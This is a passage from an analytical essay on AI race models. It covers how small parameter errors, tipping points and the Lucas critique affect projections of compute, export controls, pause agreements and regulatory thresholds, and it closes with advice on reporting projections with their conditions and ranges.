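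Strategic tipping points are equally sensitive to small errors. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the pause can begin only if the follower's catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. An estimate based on China's share of compute put the catch-up time at about 7.4 months, which would allow a short pause. If the true time were little more than two weeks shorter, no pause could begin.

Averages are misleading when a model can produce two kinds of outcome. If half of the runs end with the rivals level and half end with one a hundred times as rich as the other, the average describes neither group. Medians can also be sensitive to small changes in the model's assumptions. In Sytsma's simulations, the leader becomes a hundred times as rich as the follower in 51 percent of the runs, so the median run is in that group, but slightly different parameter ranges would move it out of the group.

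### When policy changes the parameters

Even a parameter measured accurately from past data can be wrong for the future. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relations fitted to past behaviour depend on the policies of the time, because people change their behaviour when policies change. The usual example is the relation between unemployment and inflation. Unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, but the relation weakened when governments accepted more inflation to create jobs, because workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices.

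This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any race model that someone uses to evaluate a policy. Let $y$ be an outcome such as a lab's speed, $x$ its inputs, $p$ the policy in force and $\theta$ the fitted parameters:

$$y = f\big(x, \theta(p)\big)$$

The record shows only $\theta(p_0)$, the parameters under the old policy. A modeller who changes $x$ but keeps $\theta(p_0)$ captures the policy's direct effect but misses the response to it.

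**Export controls.** The follower with a catch-up time of 7.4 months gets about 63 percent of its progress from its own research and 37 percent from diffusion. If export controls halve its compute and the research elasticity is 0.5, its own research slows to 71 percent of its former speed and its total progress slows by about 18 percent. But the follower then has more reason to copy the leader's methods, train on its outputs or steal its models. If the diffusion rate rises by half, the follower progresses as fast as before.

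Export controls may also reduce China's compute by less than the modeller assumes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A model based on official sales would omit any smuggled chips and so overestimate how much Chinese labs get from each chip.

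**Limits on finance and power.** A growth rate fitted to data from a boom may not hold after the boom ends. Epoch AI earlier estimated, from data since 2022, that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 3.3x a year. Its newer estimate is about 2.5x, based on data that start in 2024 and leave out the surge of 2023. Over three years, quarterly sales of computing power would grow about 36-fold at the older rate and 16-fold at the newer one.

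In Epoch AI's forecast of model counts, the first version of the median scenario required more electricity in 2030 than seemed reasonable, so Epoch AI lowered the scenario's spending on the largest training cluster from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion. Training would still need about 50 gigawatts, half of what Epoch AI expects to be available for all AI.

When an input runs short, labs also change how they use it. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a $10^{27}$ FLOP run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI focused on reasoning instead, which for a time gave comparable gains at much lower cost. A modeller who used earlier GPT models to estimate how capability depends on pre-training compute would have overestimated how much the chip shortage delayed capability.

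An agreement to slow AI development by capping training compute would give labs a reason to move compute to uses the cap doesn't cover, such as longer reasoning or more experiments. Erben and colleagues expect every legal definition of training compute to encourage designs that technically comply but avoid the definition's purpose. If the members of an agreement also shared the profits from advanced AI, arriving first would matter less, and a contest sensitivity fitted to today's market would lead the model to overestimate each member's temptation to cheat.

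Some models already include part of the labs' response. In Gan's model, labs that a rule forces to spend more on safety also raise their research share, which cancels some of the benefit. The rule would look more effective in a model that held the research share at its historical level.

Forecasts of how many models exceed a legal limit have the same problem. Kumar and Manning note that the rules may discourage companies from releasing models above the limit, and Epoch AI's forecast doesn't account for any effect of regulation. If many developers respond by keeping their models just below $10^{25}$ FLOP, the forecast will be too high even if compute grows exactly as predicted.

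### Which relations are more stable

The best reply to Lucas is that some relations in a race model don't describe behaviour at all. Training compute, for example, is roughly

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. Erben and colleagues compared this formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found a difference of about 6 percent. No export control or treaty will change the arithmetic, though a new kind of network might.

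| Relation | What it depends on | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to train a given model | Arithmetic | New network designs |
| Electricity needed for a given amount of compute | Chip engineering | New chips, simpler number formats |
| Time to build a chip factory or data centre | Construction and equipment | Permits, subsidies, shortages |
| Capability gained from compute with methods fixed | Regularities in training | A move from training to longer reasoning |
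| Share of compute spent on research | A lab's decisions | Prices, rules, rivals' behaviour |
| Diffusion rate | Security, publication, copying | Export controls, agreements, theft |
| Contest sensitivity | Customers and investors | Market structure, agreements |

The relations near the top are more likely to hold under a new policy than those near the bottom. The relations near the top can also rule out some projections, as the electricity check ruled out Epoch AI's first scenario.

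But the result often depends on the less stable relations. Epoch AI varied the inputs to its forecast one at a time and found that hardware efficiency and the length of training runs had little effect. Its range for those two inputs spans a factor of 3 to 10, while its range for investment in the largest cluster spans a factor of about 300 by 2030. Investment depends on what people expect AI to earn, and a new policy could change that quickly.

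Economists usually respond to the Lucas critique by estimating what firms want and what constrains them, then working out what they would choose under the new policy. Gan's model has this structure, since the labs choose new research shares whenever the rules change. However, this approach needs the labs' payoffs in place of a fitted behavioural rule, and nobody has measured those payoffs. A modeller who can't estimate them can still rerun the projection with each behavioural parameter moved in the direction the policy would push it. If the policy looks good only when nobody reacts to it, that is a strong reason not to rely on it.

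### How to report a projection

Modelers should state a projection's conditions in the same sentence as its result, so that readers don't mistake it for a finding and can recalculate if they doubt a condition. For example, they could write that AI will reach a 2,000-hour horizon in mid-2028 if the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it keeps doubling every four months, and no new policy or shortage changes that pace.

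The result also needs a range and an explanation of its sources. For the 2,000-hour milestone, changing the doubling time from 89 to 196 days moves the date by about two years. Varying the starting horizon across METR's whole interval moves it by less than a year, assuming a four-month doubling time. Better estimates of the trend would therefore narrow the range more than a better measurement of one model.

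Near a tipping point, the modeller should report both outcomes and the parameter value that separates them, instead of an average. "The lead grows if both feedbacks are above 0.15" is more useful than "the lead grows in 85 percent of runs", because the percentage depends on how wide a range the modeller chose for the feedbacks. The modeller should also identify which parameters a policy could change and give the results with those parameters changed.

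Finally, the modeller should vary the unmeasured parameters across their full plausible ranges and report which results hold throughout. The number of models above a fixed limit keeps rising in all of Kumar and Manning's percentiles and all three of Epoch AI's scenarios. The size of the increase varies widely, with Epoch AI's highest count for 2030 almost nine times its lowest. A legislator can therefore safely assume that a fixed limit will cover more and more models, but a regulator shouldn't base hiring on a particular number of models.

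Gan's finding that racing labs go faster than the best common rule would allow passes the same test, because it holds for any size of prize, provided that delay reduces risk. The finding about how other labs respond to one lab's restraint fails, because whether they speed up or slow down depends on the size of the prize.
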